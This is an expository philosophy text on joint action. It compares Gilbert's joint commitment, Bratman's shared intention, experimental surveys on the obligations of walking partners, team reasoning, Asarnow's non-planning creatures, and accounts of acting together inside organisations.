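Salomone-Sehr describes an experimental dance company whose members value their own artistic freedom and each other's. They agree that nobody has to stay in the company or follow the choreography that emerged in rehearsal. On the night of the show, they all turn up and dance the steps anyway. They seem to have performed together, although none of them was obliged to take part.

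Gilbert could treat the company as a larger version of Patty and Fred, with a joint commitment that each dancer may leave at will. But Patty and Fred keep at least one obligation, since Patty may need Fred's agreement to stay with him to the end. The dancers have agreed that they don't owe each other their presence or their steps. If a joint commitment remains, it doesn't give anyone the standing to demand a performance, which was the reason for introducing joint commitment.

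Gilbert could also say that the obligations exist and the dancers have agreed to act as if they didn't. Salomone-Sehr points out that she allows people to proceed on such terms, and thinks she should then concede that something other than obligation makes the performance joint. He proposes the choreography, which coordinates the dancers' steps whether or not they owe it to one another to follow it.

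The dancers' agreement may matter, because Gilbert thinks agreements are themselves joint commitments. The company could then be based on a joint commitment to have no further obligations. That would make the agreement a joint achievement, but it wouldn't explain why the dancing is one.

Workplaces raise another difficulty for Gilbert's account. In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr argues that employees of a large firm can work together without a joint commitment, because somebody else designed their roles and they act to fulfill their job duties, not to advance a goal of the firm. Gilbert's provision for following one person's decisions might cover roles that someone else designed, but not workers who never act for the sake of the common goal, since her definition requires each participant to do so.

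### Asking people about walking away

Gilbert and Bratman disagree about what walking partners owe each other, and both rely on their own sense of it. Researchers have to infer commitment in children and apes from behaviour, but they can ask adults about it.

In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), Gomez-Lavin and Rachar gave American adults short stories and asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, what the characters owed each other. In one story, which follows Bratman's example, two people walk down Fifth Avenue from 65th Street until one turns off at 59th. In the control version they only walk beside each other. In the "low" version they spot each other and chat, and in the "high" version they also laugh and keep pace.

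Of these readers, 160 said whether the person left behind had a right to "call out" the other. The median answer was 0 in the control version and 1 in the low version, a small but reliable difference. Few people thought the right was strong. Another 171 readers said whether the person leaving should notify the other. The difference between walking side by side and walking together was much larger for this question.

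A further 153 people read about Alexander, who comes across Will and his broken-down car, and rated Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving. The median rating was 0 when Alexander just walked past, 4 when he had pushed the car for a few seconds, and 3.5 when he had offered help and pushed for many minutes. People gave his obligation to help in the first place low ratings in every version, so the duty to say something before leaving seems to come from having joined in.

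None of this tested Gilbert's most distinctive claim, that Alexander or the walker would need the other's agreement. In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) therefore asked 214 people whether the person who leaves has to ask permission. They added a version in which the walkers exchange promises.

| Version of the walk | Median rating for acting together (0–6) | Median rating for having to seek permission (0–6) |
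|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 1 | 0 |
| Spot each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 |
| Also laugh and keep pace | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange promises | 4 | 3 |

Readers judged the laughing walkers to be as much together as the promisers, but rated their need for permission much lower. The researchers conclude that the need for permission comes from promising, not from acting together. The evidence is weaker than the medians suggest, because the difference in permission ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

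In a follow-up with 192 people, who all read the low version, the median was 5 for a duty to notify and 1 for a duty to seek permission. People who answered the permission question first gave a median togetherness rating of 2, compared with 4 in every other group. This suggests that people's sense of whether two walkers are together is not very firm, since one earlier question can halve the rating.

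Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, objected to the wording, among other things. One question was whether the walker "should" notify, and the other was whether he "has to" seek permission. People often think they should do something, such as vote in a local election, without thinking that they have to. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, reworded the permission question to use "should", put it to 101 new participants, and stood by their conclusion.

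Löhr also suggested that people who say a walker should notify their partner may be thinking of politeness. The reply is that this would help Bratman only if some kinds of joint action lack politeness norms. If those norms apply whenever people act together, joint action does bring obligations, though weaker ones than Gilbert claims.

A later experiment complicates the division between notifying and seeking permission. In *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024) told some of their 326 participants about two men breaking into a cash machine, one of whom suddenly leaves with the bag meant for the money. Others read about two people who collect the notes from a faulty machine and return them to the bank. The median rating for needing permission to leave was 2 for the thieves and 0.5 for the honest pair. When the characters had exchanged promises, the medians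 were 3 and 2, but neither was significantly higher than without promises.

People also judged that the thieves had the stronger duty to notify, with a median rating of 5. This counts against Bratman's view that a claim on one's partner in a seriously immoral project is just bluff. For the honest pair the median was 2, not significantly above the 1 that people gave when there was no joint action. So the duty to notify, which had strong support in the Fifth Avenue case, may not be present in every joint action either. The thieves may have seemed to owe each other more because they had obviously planned the job, or because more was at stake.

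In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) used Gilbert's own examples in three preregistered experiments to test her claim that a shared intention can survive when nobody personally intends to carry it out. In the first, 92 people read about Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. In one version, Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill," after she and Ned have each secretly decided to go only halfway.

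Olive's statement is true according to Gilbert's theory, but readers rated its accuracy at 2.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.56 when neither hiker had changed their mind. It was rated no more accurate than in a version where the two had never had a joint plan. Ratings of Ned and Olive's commitment to reaching the top also fell, from 4.08 to 2.43. A second experiment, with 91 people and the wording "We will walk to the top of the hill", gave similar results.

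The third experiment's results fit Gilbert's account better. In it, 63 people read about two tennis players who had each privately decided to stop early. Readers found "We are playing a 5-set match" about as accurate as when neither player had changed their mind, but they still saw less commitment. Ratings of obligation did not differ between versions in any of the experiments, perhaps because "obligation" is too strong a word for a hike.

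It is harder for Gilbert than for many other philosophers to dismiss surveys like these by saying that ordinary people are confused about the concept, because she holds that people who share an intention understand what they owe each other. She could give up that claim, or point out that in these stories both people change their minds, which leaves open whether one person alone could end the intention. But the experiments so far suggest that, at least in some cases, people expect a partner who leaves to say so, and they provide little evidence that people think a casual companion needs permission to leave.

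### Searle's we-intention

Searle also thinks that acting together requires something other than ordinary individual intentions, but he locates it in each person's mind. He criticizes an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On their view, a member of a group has the intention needed for acting together if she intends to do her part in some activity, believes that it can succeed, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

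The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Searle's counterexample. The graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people serve the common good by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and believes that the others will do the same. They meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not acting together.

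Now suppose that the graduates had first made a pact to help humanity in this way. Each would then do the same things, but as his share of a joint project. Searle thinks the case without a pact lacks cooperation. Specifying that each graduate intends to do his part "in our shared activity" would assume what needs explaining. Searle concludes that the *we-intention* is basic and cannot be analysed in terms of "I" intentions.

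A we-intention belongs to one person, who can have it even when she is mistaken about whether anyone else is taking part. Someone who thinks she is helping to push a stalled car can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if the other person is only stretching his calves against it, or if she is hallucinating him. Placing we-intentions in individuals lets Searle avoid group minds, but it means that a we-intention doesn't guarantee that people are acting together.

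Searle does not say how two people's we-intentions must be related for them to share an intention. If one person we-intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other that they spend it working in the library, they share nothing. Even if they both intend to go to the beach, they may have incompatible ideas about how to get there, or pay no attention to what the other intends. Bratman's conditions on meshing and interlocking deal with this problem. A we-intention presumably includes some plan for what "we" will do, but nothing in Searle's account makes it a *common* plan. Two strangers whose we-intentions matched purely by luck would not be partners.

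### "What should we do?"

Team reasoning is one explanation of the difference that Searle treats as basic. The economist Michael Bacharach developed the idea, and Gold and Sugden use it to explain collective intentions. On this approach, partners differ from strangers in the question they ask when deciding what to do.

The usual illustration is a game called Hi-Lo. Ann and Bob must each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ.

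High is obviously the right choice, but this is surprisingly hard to show by asking what each player should do given what the other will do. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose High with probability *p*. High is then worth 10*p* to her on average, and Low is worth 1 − *p*. High is better when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11.

This is a low bar. If Ann treats Bob's choice as a coin toss, High is worth 5 to her and Low only 0.5. But Bob is trying to work out what Ann will do, and if he expects her to choose Low, he does best to choose Low himself. Each person's reasoning therefore depends on the other's. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, and the rule "do what is best given what the other does" doesn't determine which to expect.

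A team reasoner asks "What should *we* do?" If Ann reasons this way, she compares combinations of choices, sees that both choosing High is best for the two of them, and chooses High. She can find the best combination without estimating *p*, but she needs some reason to think that Bob is approaching the game in the same way, since otherwise her choice might be wasted.

Team reasoning also gives a plausible answer in the case of the two fishers. If they want the largest total, both should hold back, for a total of 6, compared with 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. The risk is greater than in Hi-Lo, because a fisher who holds back when her partner doesn't loses out to her partner.

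This account of shared intention looks at how an intention was formed. Ann may simply intend to choose High, with no special "we" in her intention, but it is collective because she reached it by asking what the two of them should do. Searle's graduates fit this account well. The selfish ones each ask "What should I do?", whereas those who make a pact ask "What should we do?" and conclude that each should go and get rich. The two groups behave the same way, and most of their day-to-day intentions might also be the same.

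The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether an intention reached this way carries a commitment to the whole activity. Once Ann has decided on High, she is committed to her own choice. If something went wrong for Bob, she would have to ask again what they should do before she had a reason to help him. Team reasoning also doesn't by itself give Bob standing to rebuke her if she chooses Low.

Team reasoning involves a common plan, because the answer to "What should we do?" assigns each person an action for a common purpose. Ann and Bob don't need to agree on this plan or tell each other about it, since each can work it out alone. This only works if there is a single best answer. If both choosing Low also paid 10 each, there would be two equally good answers, and Ann and Bob would need a convention, a conversation or luck to choose the same one.

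### Lighter kinds of shared intention

Bratman's interlocking intentions require people to have intentions about one another's intentions, which seems a lot to ask of a toddler. Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, proposes a "lite" notion of shared intention based on Bacharach's work. On this account, a person frames the task as one that faces "us", identifies with the group, and uses team reasoning, which means working out her part from what the group should do. Pacherie argues that this demands less of a child's theory of mind. She accepts that it has limits, and that people sometimes need other routes to a shared intention.

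Blomberg is looking for something equally undemanding that also explains why partners don't simply force each other. Suppose that, to get dinner made, one cook handcuffs the other to a broken oven door so that the second cook's weight keeps it shut. Both may intend that they cook dinner, but they are not cooperating. Bratman's interlocking condition excludes this case. Gilbert and Pacherie appear to have an easier solution, in which people think of themselves as if they were parts of one agent.

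Blomberg argues that this isn't enough, because a person can act for the sake of an imagined group agent's goal and still rationally use brute force on the group's other members. The cook with the handcuffs might sincerely think that "the kitchen team" needs its door held shut.

He thinks the idea works if people instead act as if they were parts of a single, properly functioning *body*. A hand that the other hand has to drag into place is not working properly. So someone who thinks of her partner as she thinks of her own other hand expects him to move himself, and she doesn't need any intentions about his intentions.

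Blomberg intends this account to cover only cooperative joint action, and he allows that some joint actions may include a little force. If the oven door breaks at a crucial moment, one cook might shove the other against it and apologise later, and they might still have cooked the dinner together.

Both proposals still rely on shared intention. Pacherie uses the term in her subtitle, and Blomberg explains what he calls a shared cooperative intention. Like Gilbert and Searle, they offer thinner or different versions of it that don't need interlocking plans. Salomone-Sehr's vain dancers pose a stronger challenge to the Shared Intention Thesis. They seem to perform together without reasoning as a team or thinking of the company as one body.

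Team reasoning does, however, loosen the connection between shared intention and planning. In Hi-Lo, Ann and Bob each choose only once. They act on a common plan in the sense that each picks out a combination of choices and does their part in it. But neither needs an intention that persists over time or guides later decisions, so agents who only ever decide what to do now could, in principle, reason the same way.

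## Acting together on desires, without plans

Many agents pursue goals without planning ahead. Bratman's examples include squirrels, dogs and cats. Such agents can't meet his conditions for acting together, because they lack the kind of intentions he describes. Game theory applies to them but doesn't easily distinguish companions from strangers. The simplest accounts of joint action start from infants, and so leave out non-planners who know a fair amount about other minds. Asarnow tries to fill this gap by arguing that agents who never plan can act together in much the same way as planners do on a short walk.

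As Butterfill and Sinigaglia point out, Bratman allows that an individual agent can act intentionally on beliefs and desires alone, even if it can't form intentions. Asarnow asks whether two such agents could also act together.

### Building a mind one capacity at a time

Asarnow borrows his method, "creature construction", from the philosopher Paul Grice. He imagines an agent with a very simple mind, works out what two such agents could do together, then adds another capacity and repeats the exercise. At each stage he checks how close the pair has come to Bratman's conditions. Like Bratman, he seeks only sufficient conditions.

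The creatures start with beliefs and desires. A desire may lead a creature to stop deliberating, ignore other options or look for means of satisfying it, but it doesn't have to. Asarnow assumes that a creature that does none of these things isn't irrational. Desires vary in strength, and other things being equal, the creatures act on the strongest. A creature that "most wants" to walk wants to walk more than it wants anything it believes is incompatible with walking.

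*Creature 1* has beliefs about what others do, but its desires concern only itself. It is like the agent in elementary game theory, who cares about dollars or years in prison. Two such creatures walk side by side when each correctly believes that both are walking, and each most wants to walk given that the other is walking. Two fishers who both overfish could meet the same conditions, and so could the strangers on Fifth Avenue. Asarnow agrees that this is far from acting together.

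*Creature 2* also has desires about what others do. If it wants another creature to act alongside it, it has what Asarnow calls the *taste for sociality*. Each member of the pair now most wants both of them to walk, which resembles Bratman's requirement that each person intend that *they* walk. This desire also makes some helping possible, which merely liking company would not. A creature that wants its neighbour to keep walking may come to want whatever that requires, and so urge the neighbour on or clear something out of its path.

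Creature 2 can also want each of them to walk if and only if the other does. This is a rough version of Bratman's requirement that each intention persist only if the other does. But the dependence comes from the desire's causal force, not from a norm the creature accepts. And because Creature 2 has no theory of mind, its desire can concern only what the other creature does, not what the other wants. The strangers who block the aisle of a plane, each treating the other as a useful object, are in roughly this position, and they don't seem to be acting together.

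*Creature 3* can have both beliefs and desires about what others believe and want. Asarnow calls this *cognitive-conative* theory of mind, and thinks discussions of theory of mind tend to neglect the desires. A creature with only the beliefs might notice that its neighbour was reluctant to walk, but it couldn't want the neighbour to be keener.

With this capacity, the creatures can meet counterparts of Bratman's remaining conditions. Each must correctly believe that both are walking, and they must also meet the conditions in this table.

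| What the two creatures want or believe | The condition of Bratman's that it imitates |
|---|---|
| Each most wants both of them to walk | Each intends that they walk |
| Each most wants this to come about partly through their desires to walk | Interlocking intentions, which exclude abduction |
| Each most wants each of them to walk if and only if the other does, partly from a desire to walk | Interdependent intentions |
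| Each most wants their walking to respond to what the other wants and does | Mutual responsiveness, which excludes a fixed routine |
| Each most wants neither of them to do anything incompatible with what the other most wants | Meshing subplans, which exclude trickery |
| All of this is common true belief | Common knowledge |

*Common true belief* has the same layers as common knowledge. Each creature believes that the other conditions hold, believes that the other creature believes it, and so on. The beliefs must be true but need not amount to knowledge.

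### Two walkers and a shop window

Suppose Nell and Otto, both examples of Creature 3, are walking down Fifth Avenue. They meet all these conditions, and for now everything goes smoothly. They keep an eye on each other because each wants both of them to walk. Nell slows down when Otto falls behind and moves a rubbish bag out of his way.

They can also bargain. If Nell prefers the sunny side of the pavement and Otto prefers the shade, neither wants to settle the matter by dragging or deceiving the other, so they might walk along the edge of the shade. But they can't make the more natural bargain of walking in the sun now and in the shade after 60th Street, because neither can form an intention about what to do at 60th Street, and Nell may not want to cross when they get there. Asarnow treats bargaining and planning together as separate functions, and credits the creatures only with bargaining.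 But many bargains are agreements about who gets what later, so creatures without plans will be poor at bargaining too.

Nell and Otto also can't plan a party. They may both want to hold one on Saturday, but this doesn't settle the date, so they can't organise the invitations and the shopping around it. Asarnow adds that they couldn't manage a corporation or govern a state together.

Now suppose Nell notices a pair of boots in a shop window, and her desire to look at them becomes stronger than her desire that she and Otto keep walking, so she stops. Otto might try to coax her along, or he might stop too, since he wants each of them to walk only if the other does. But Nell has done nothing irrational, because her desire to walk didn't commit her to walking.

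If Nell were instead a planner who intended to walk to the park with Otto, her intention would dispose her to ignore the boots, and to rule out stopping if she did notice them. If she stopped on a whim anyway, she would be open to criticism by the standards of her own plans.

### From a short walk to the parity thesis

Asarnow's *parity thesis* is that if Bratman's planners count as acting together, so do certain agents who don't plan. In its simplest form, the thesis would apply to any pair like Nell and Otto who meet the conditions in the table. Asarnow restricts it because creatures can have desires without acting on them. For example, Nell might want Otto to keep walking but not bother to move the rubbish bag.

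Asarnow therefore considers only *success cases*, in which the creatures' desires last for the whole walk, lead them to want the necessary means, and move them to act. This can seem to beg the question, since it keeps only the pairs who happen to behave like partners. He replies that Bratman relies on something similar when he requires that people's intentions actually be interdependent, not just that people believe they are.

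The comparison is only partly convincing. If two people's intentions are interdependent, each would give up the walk if the other did, but a success case requires only that the right desires happened to last and be effective. Still, the restriction doesn't assume that the creatures are acting together. A critic can accept that Nell and Otto had these desires and acted on them, and still say that too much of it was luck.

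Bratman's third job for a shared intention is to get people to plan together. Asarnow argues that acting together doesn't always require joint planning, using an example from Bratman. Two people spot each other at 65th Street, walk along chatting, and part at 59th. They seem to be walking together even if neither is prepared to plan anything with the other. Asarnow therefore compares his creatures only with planners whose joint action is spontaneous and deliberately temporary.

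A lot depends on this example, and Bratman describes it differently. He says that the two people briefly share an intention to walk together. Asarnow summarises the planning job as motivating people to plan together "if need be", and there may be no need on a walk of six blocks. If roadworks closed the pavement at 62nd Street, the two would probably work out a way round. Asarnow needs a pair who wouldn't be ready to plan even then, and it's less obvious that such a pair would be walking together. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's surveys suggest that ordinary people aren't sure whether even the original pair are walking together.

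Other spontaneous cases are more convincing. Leferman (2021), in *How We Do What We Do*, describes two picnickers caught in a sudden downpour. One packs up the food, the other grabs the blanket, and they run for the car. In another case, two passers-by going in opposite directions help a very large man to his feet after he has fallen. Neither pair has planned or agreed on anything beforehand. Leferman argues that such cases are central to joint action and that existing theories can't explain them.

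This supports Asarnow's decision to take spontaneous action seriously, but Leferman explains it very differently. He thinks the passers-by act together because they both grasp a reason that applies to them as a group, namely that the two of them ought to help the man up. He also argues that it isn't enough for each person to intend the joint action. An account on which each person merely desires it would presumably have the same problem.

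### Is the cooperation too precarious?

Nell's behaviour at the shop window suggests what Asarnow calls the precariousness objection. Even when two such creatures walk together successfully, their walk depends on desires that could have changed at any moment. Planners have intentions, and part of what intentions do is keep them going. Planners are also subject to rational requirements that support the joint action. A planner is irrational if she intends that she and her companion both walk but won't do what she believes is necessary for her companion to walk, whereas Nell would not be irrational if she refused to do it.

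Asarnow first replies that planners are often irrational. They forget about means, give in to temptation and make plans that conflict. Yet nobody thinks a scatterbrained planner can't go for a walk with a friend. He doubts that fragility can disqualify Nell and Otto's joint action if it doesn't disqualify the planner's.

This is a good answer to the claim that joint action has to be reliable, but a weaker one to the point about rationality. The scatterbrained planner violates a norm that applies to her when she wanders off, and her companion can point this out, whereas Nell violates no such norm if she does the same. Someone who thinks that partners must be rationally committed to what they are doing can therefore accept everything Asarnow says about unreliable planners.

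His other reply is to add *Creature 4*, which has everything Creature 3 has and can also form *volitions*. A volition is a decision to do something now or in the very near future. A creature with a volition to walk will generally walk if nothing prevents it, whereas a mere desire to walk might have no effect. Volitions usually last a short time and are subject to a norm of rationality. For simplicity, Asarnow takes this norm to be that a creature should choose the option with the highest expected satisfaction of its current desires.

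Two such creatures meet the same conditions as before, with decisions in place of desires. Each decides that they will both walk partly by way of their volitions to walk, and the other conditions in the table change in the same way. This brings back the problem of how one person can settle what two people will do, which doesn't arise for desires because anyone can want something that isn't up to them. Asarnow says only that such decisions may have to meet the same requirement as intentions. His creatures may therefore need Bratman's solution, in which each can count on the other to carry on if she herself does.

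Suppose Nell now has volitions and returns to Fifth Avenue. Continuing the walk would satisfy her desires to degree 6, and looking in a typical shop window to degree 4, so she decides to walk. If she reconsiders at the next shop, her desires and beliefs are the same, so it would be irrational to decide to stop. But looking at the boots would satisfy her desires to degree 8. A volition doesn't dispose her to ignore them, and once she has noticed them, the rational thing for her to do is stop.

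Volitions therefore protect the walk from dithering but not from temptation, as Asarnow accepts. They also give Nell some rational commitment to helping Otto, because if she strongly wants him to keep walking and believes he needs her help, it will often be irrational for her not to help. But the commitment lasts only as long as those desires do, and part of the objection was that they are fickle.

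This matters less on a short walk, because Bratman's pair on Fifth Avenue are free to part whenever they like, and it isn't clear that either needs an intention strong enough to resist the temptation to stop at a shop window. The final parity thesis is that if planners on a spontaneous, temporary walk count as acting together, then so do creatures with volitions in a success case. The argument for this comparison is fairly strong, but it gives no reason to think that creatures like Nell could carry a piano up four flights of stairs when both would rather stop at the second.

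Asarnow concludes that people can act together without a shared intention, and that extending agency between people doesn't require extending it over time. Conversely, Bratman allows in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that some creatures may plan individually, and be good at strategic interaction, without being able to share intentions. His claim that acting over time and acting together have a common core in planning is about humans, and Asarnow finds it plausible that many adults use the same capacities for both.

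### Are volitions just short-term intentions?

Asarnow defines a volition as an intention about the present or the very near future. He says he uses a different word to avoid confusion with Bratman's intentions, but leaves open whether volitions and Bratman's intentions are different kinds of mental state.

He does describe real differences in how they function. Volitions don't screen out other options, and they are only the result of reasoning, never the starting point for working out means. A creature with volitions consults its desires again when it considers what to do next.

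Whether Creature 4 is a case of acting together without shared intention depends on how broadly one uses the term. For Bratman, a shared intention has to lead people to plan together, so these creatures don't have one. But a defender of the Shared Intention Thesis could use the term for whatever makes it true that "we intend" to walk, and say that two interlocking volitions make it true for as long as they last. Asarnow would then have shown that shared intentions can be shorter-lived and simpler than the ones Bratman describes, not that people can act together without them.

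Asarnow wants creatures with volitions to accept a norm of rationality, because this makes their behaviour more dependable. Bratman thinks that accepting such a norm is, roughly, having a general intention to conform to it. If Bratman is right, Creature 4 has at least one intention after all. Asarnow doubts this because he thinks a creature could accept a norm without being capable of complex planning.

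Neither worry affects Creature 3, which has only beliefs and desires. Creature 3 is therefore the better counterexample to the Shared Intention Thesis, but it is more vulnerable than Creature 4 to the precariousness objection. A defender of the thesis can press that objection against Creature 3 and say that Creature 4 has short-term shared intentions.

### How much the creatures need to know about minds

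Asarnow's creatures do without plans, but they still need a sophisticated theory of mind. For example, Nell believes that Otto wants both of them to walk partly because they want to. She also believes that he believes she wants the same. These beliefs don't have to count as knowledge, but this does little to simplify them.

Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, raises a difficulty for Bratman. If doing things with others helps children to understand minds, the earliest joint actions can't already require much of that understanding, but sharing an intention in Bratman's sense does. Replacing the intentions with desires doesn't solve this, because Nell still has to think about what Otto wants and believes.

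Asarnow isn't offering an account of infants. He expects many real agents to have more theory of mind than an infant and less capacity for planning than an adult. He also suspects that common true belief may be unnecessary. Bratman wants common knowledge mainly because people who share an intention go on to plan together, and the creatures Asarnow describes don't. If they can bargain without common true belief, the condition can be dropped. That would remove the layers of belief about belief, but the creatures would still need desires about each other's desires.

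Asarnow also asks how each creature would find out what the other most wants, but he does not settle the question. They may need some ability to communicate, though he thinks it plausible that this would not require planning. He suggests that great apes might lack the taste for sociality, or desires about other minds, but gives no evidence for either hypothesis.

### What later writers make of the argument

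Asarnow says that the interest of his argument depends on his pluralism. A pluralist can treat walks with and without planning as two sophisticated kinds of social interaction, only one of which extends over time.

Someone who believes there is only one kind of shared agency could define it to exclude Nell and Otto. Rachar, for instance, describes shared agency as a distinctive kind of sociality that involves interdependent planning. On that definition the creatures don't qualify, however well they get on. But it would also exclude the pair who part at 59th Street if they aren't ready to plan together, so pointing to that pair isn't enough to defend the definition. Pluralism makes the result easier to accept but also less threatening to Bratman, who can say he was describing a different and more demanding kind of joint action.

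Salomone-Sehr agrees with Asarnow that joint action doesn't require shared intention, but he wants one definition for every case and sees no plausible sense in which people could act together without a common plan. His definition could still include Nell and Otto, because he allows plans that specify a goal and none of the steps, and a common plan doesn't have to be anybody's intention. "Keep walking together while we both feel like it" might be enough if it helps explain why they both keep walking. Nell and Otto would then have a common plan in his sense, even though neither is a planner in Bratman's sense.

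Butterfill and Sinigaglia put Asarnow's account in a family inspired by Bratman's. Accounts in this family explain joint action by ordinary individual attitudes whose contents interlock. Asarnow's account fits because it keeps the structure of Bratman's conditions and changes the attitudes. Nell and Otto differ from two strangers because of what each wants and believes about the other, just as Bratman's walkers differ from the Stranger because of what they intend. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own proposal departs further from Bratman, since it distinguishes companions from strangers without mentioning their mental states.

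## A common plan that the participants need not intend

Asarnow's creatures act together although neither of them plans anything. At work, by contrast, people often carry out an elaborate plan that somebody else made, and many of them don't care whether it succeeds. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, points out that armies, factories and software companies depend on such people, whereas philosophers have mostly studied activities like duets and house-painting, in which the participants are equals and all keen to take part. He asks whether their theories still apply when some participants give orders and others only want their wages.

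### Orders and indifferent workers

Authority is the easier of the two to accommodate. Suppose some friends sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they failed to coordinate during storms and put everyone in danger, so this time they appoint a captain. Shapiro argues that the captain still meets Bratman's condition on meshing subplans, since she can't dock in Maine if the crew are set on Nova Scotia. But she can make the plans mesh by giving an order, whereas equals would have to bargain. Each member of the crew intends to adopt her orders as part of his own plans, so a sailor who ignores an order is irrational by the standards of his own intentions. Accommodating authority means dropping Bratman's requirement of mutual responsiveness, because the crew may respond to the captain and not to each other.

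Indifference causes more trouble for the view that people who act together must intend the joint activity. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1000 each to do as he tells them. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting, and Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, since he will get his money anyway. If Baker intended that they paint the house, he would do something, such as pick up the brush himself, warn Abel or try to persuade Charlie to stay. He does nothing, so he apparently never had that intention. Yet Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two men will have painted the house together.

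If Abel paid only for a finished house, both men would have a reason to intend that they finish it, however much they disliked him, and Bratman's account could apply after all.

Large groups raise a separate problem for Bratman's account. He argues that one person can intend what several people will do because their intentions depend on each other. Shapiro imagines three people planning a party, each happy to go ahead as long as at least one other person helps. If one drops out, the other two will carry on, so none of them can think that his own intention settles whether there will be a party. Bratman could reply that a party given by two people is a different joint action from one given by three. But this reply requires people to know who else is taking part, and most Microsoft employees don't know who most of their colleagues are.

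Shapiro accepts the three functions that Bratman gives to shared intention but thinks other attitudes can perform them. Abel's plan coordinates the painters' actions, the tasks he assigns fit together, and he settles any disputes. The painters only have to intend to do what he says. On Shapiro's account, a group acts together when it has a shared plan, each member intentionally follows his own part, they resolve conflicts peacefully and openly, all this is common knowledge, and the activity takes place because they have the plan and follow it. A plan is shared if somebody designed it at least partly so that the members could carry out the activity by following it, and if most of them accept it. To accept the plan, Baker only has to do his scraping and let Charlie get on with the painting. He needn't know the rest of the plan as long as he could find out the parts that affect him.

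People may even act together without anyone intending the result. Suppose a father asks his two children to pick up their toys but makes clear that he isn't insisting. He hopes they will tidy the room, but he doesn't intend it, because a request doesn't settle whether they will. Each child picks up toys to please him but hopes the other won't, so as to look better by comparison. Shapiro thinks they still clean the room together.

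Shared plans can also create offices, such as a presidency, whose authority remains when someone new takes over. A boss can then have authority over a worker who does not intend to obey her, because most of the others accept the plan that gives her that authority.

Shapiro concedes that participants in very large undertakings do not always act together. The masons who laid the first foundations of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in the nineteenth century, for example, did not work together with the people laying bricks there now. He prefers to say that they all *participated* in building it. A defender of the Shared Intention Thesis might use this concession to argue that the members of a huge organisation also participate in a project without acting together.

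### Playing a role

Ritchie, in Fiebich's collection *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), focuses on organisations. In her main example, a consulting firm sets up a team across several offices to find out whether one company should merge with another. Two members, Kai and Simona, have never heard of each other, so neither can have intentions about the other's intentions. Simona had no say in the team's goal and may only want to keep her job. Layla passes on her findings, as her role requires, without ever thinking in terms of "we". Ritchie argues that these people cooperate, at least minimally, because they play roles in an organised group and those roles contribute to a collective goal.

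The roles come with duties to other members, so the parts of a car engine don't cooperate, however well they fit together. Ritchie allows that people may need shared intentions to set up an organisation, but says they can do without them once it exists. She leaves open whether the members of a spy network cooperate if they know neither each other nor what they are working towards, and says that one could adapt the account to fit either answer.

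However, the consulting team is not a clean counterexample to the Shared Intention Thesis. In Ritchie's description, every member knows the team's goal and intends to play her role in order to meet it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks intentions much like these are enough. He requires only that each person have a *participatory intention*, which is an intention to contribute to what the group does. The contribution may help bring about the group's act, form part of it, or express something about it, and the person needn't intend that the group succeed. Refuting even this weak version of the thesis requires a joint action whose participants don't intend to contribute to it at all. Baker may be such a participant, since he intends only to do what Abel tells him.

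### The ballet argument

Salomone-Sehr adapts an argument of Shapiro's to build a more careful case from the vain dancers. Each dancer keeps strictly to her own part and would rather have the stage to herself. An authoritarian choreographer has designed the ballet, assigned the parts and kept every decision for himself. The example needs both the vanity and the authoritarian choreographer because the dancers might share an intention in two ways.

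Because the dancers are vain, each intends only her own steps, which differ from the others'. If the others didn't turn up, she wouldn't ring to ask where they were, but would happily dance alone. So the dancers don't have intentions with much the same content, unlike Karl and Rosa, who each intend that they paint their house.

Alternatively, the company itself might have an intention that its members lack. In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr considers Christian List and Philip Pettit's proposal that a group can have a mind of its own if it has a procedure for combining its members' attitudes. A hiring committee might vote on its criteria, then vote on how well each applicant meets them, and so end up intending to hire John, whom no member would have chosen. The ballet company has no such procedure. The dancers' views play no part in the decision, and only the choreographer intends to stage the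 ballet. *Cooperation* makes the same point with an old-fashioned firm whose director listens to his employees' reports and then decides alone.

The firm's activities have a purpose, which a defender of group intentions might cite in reply, but an activity can serve a purpose without anyone intending it. Employees may work staggered shifts because this raises output and therefore profit, without being committed to profit themselves. Similarly, an individual's driving below the speed limit serves to prevent accidents even if the driver only wants to avoid a ticket.

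The dancers don't have Kutz's participatory intentions either. Suppose the choreographer dismisses all but one of them and turns the group piece into a solo. If the remaining dancer had intended to contribute to a group piece, she would now have to do something different. But she is delighted and continues with the same steps. Kutz suggests at one point that contributing knowingly may be enough, in which case the dancers would count as acting together. Salomone-Sehr objects that heavy coffee drinkers would then count too, if they know that they are helping to deplete the water supply where coffee grows.

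The argument works better for some dances than for others. If a dancer's part is to lift her partner at a certain moment, she can't intend that part without intending something about him. But the Shared Intention Thesis is about every joint action, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, and a row of dancers who have each memorised a separate sequence is one. A defender of the thesis would have to say that these dancers aren't performing together, which few people watching would accept.

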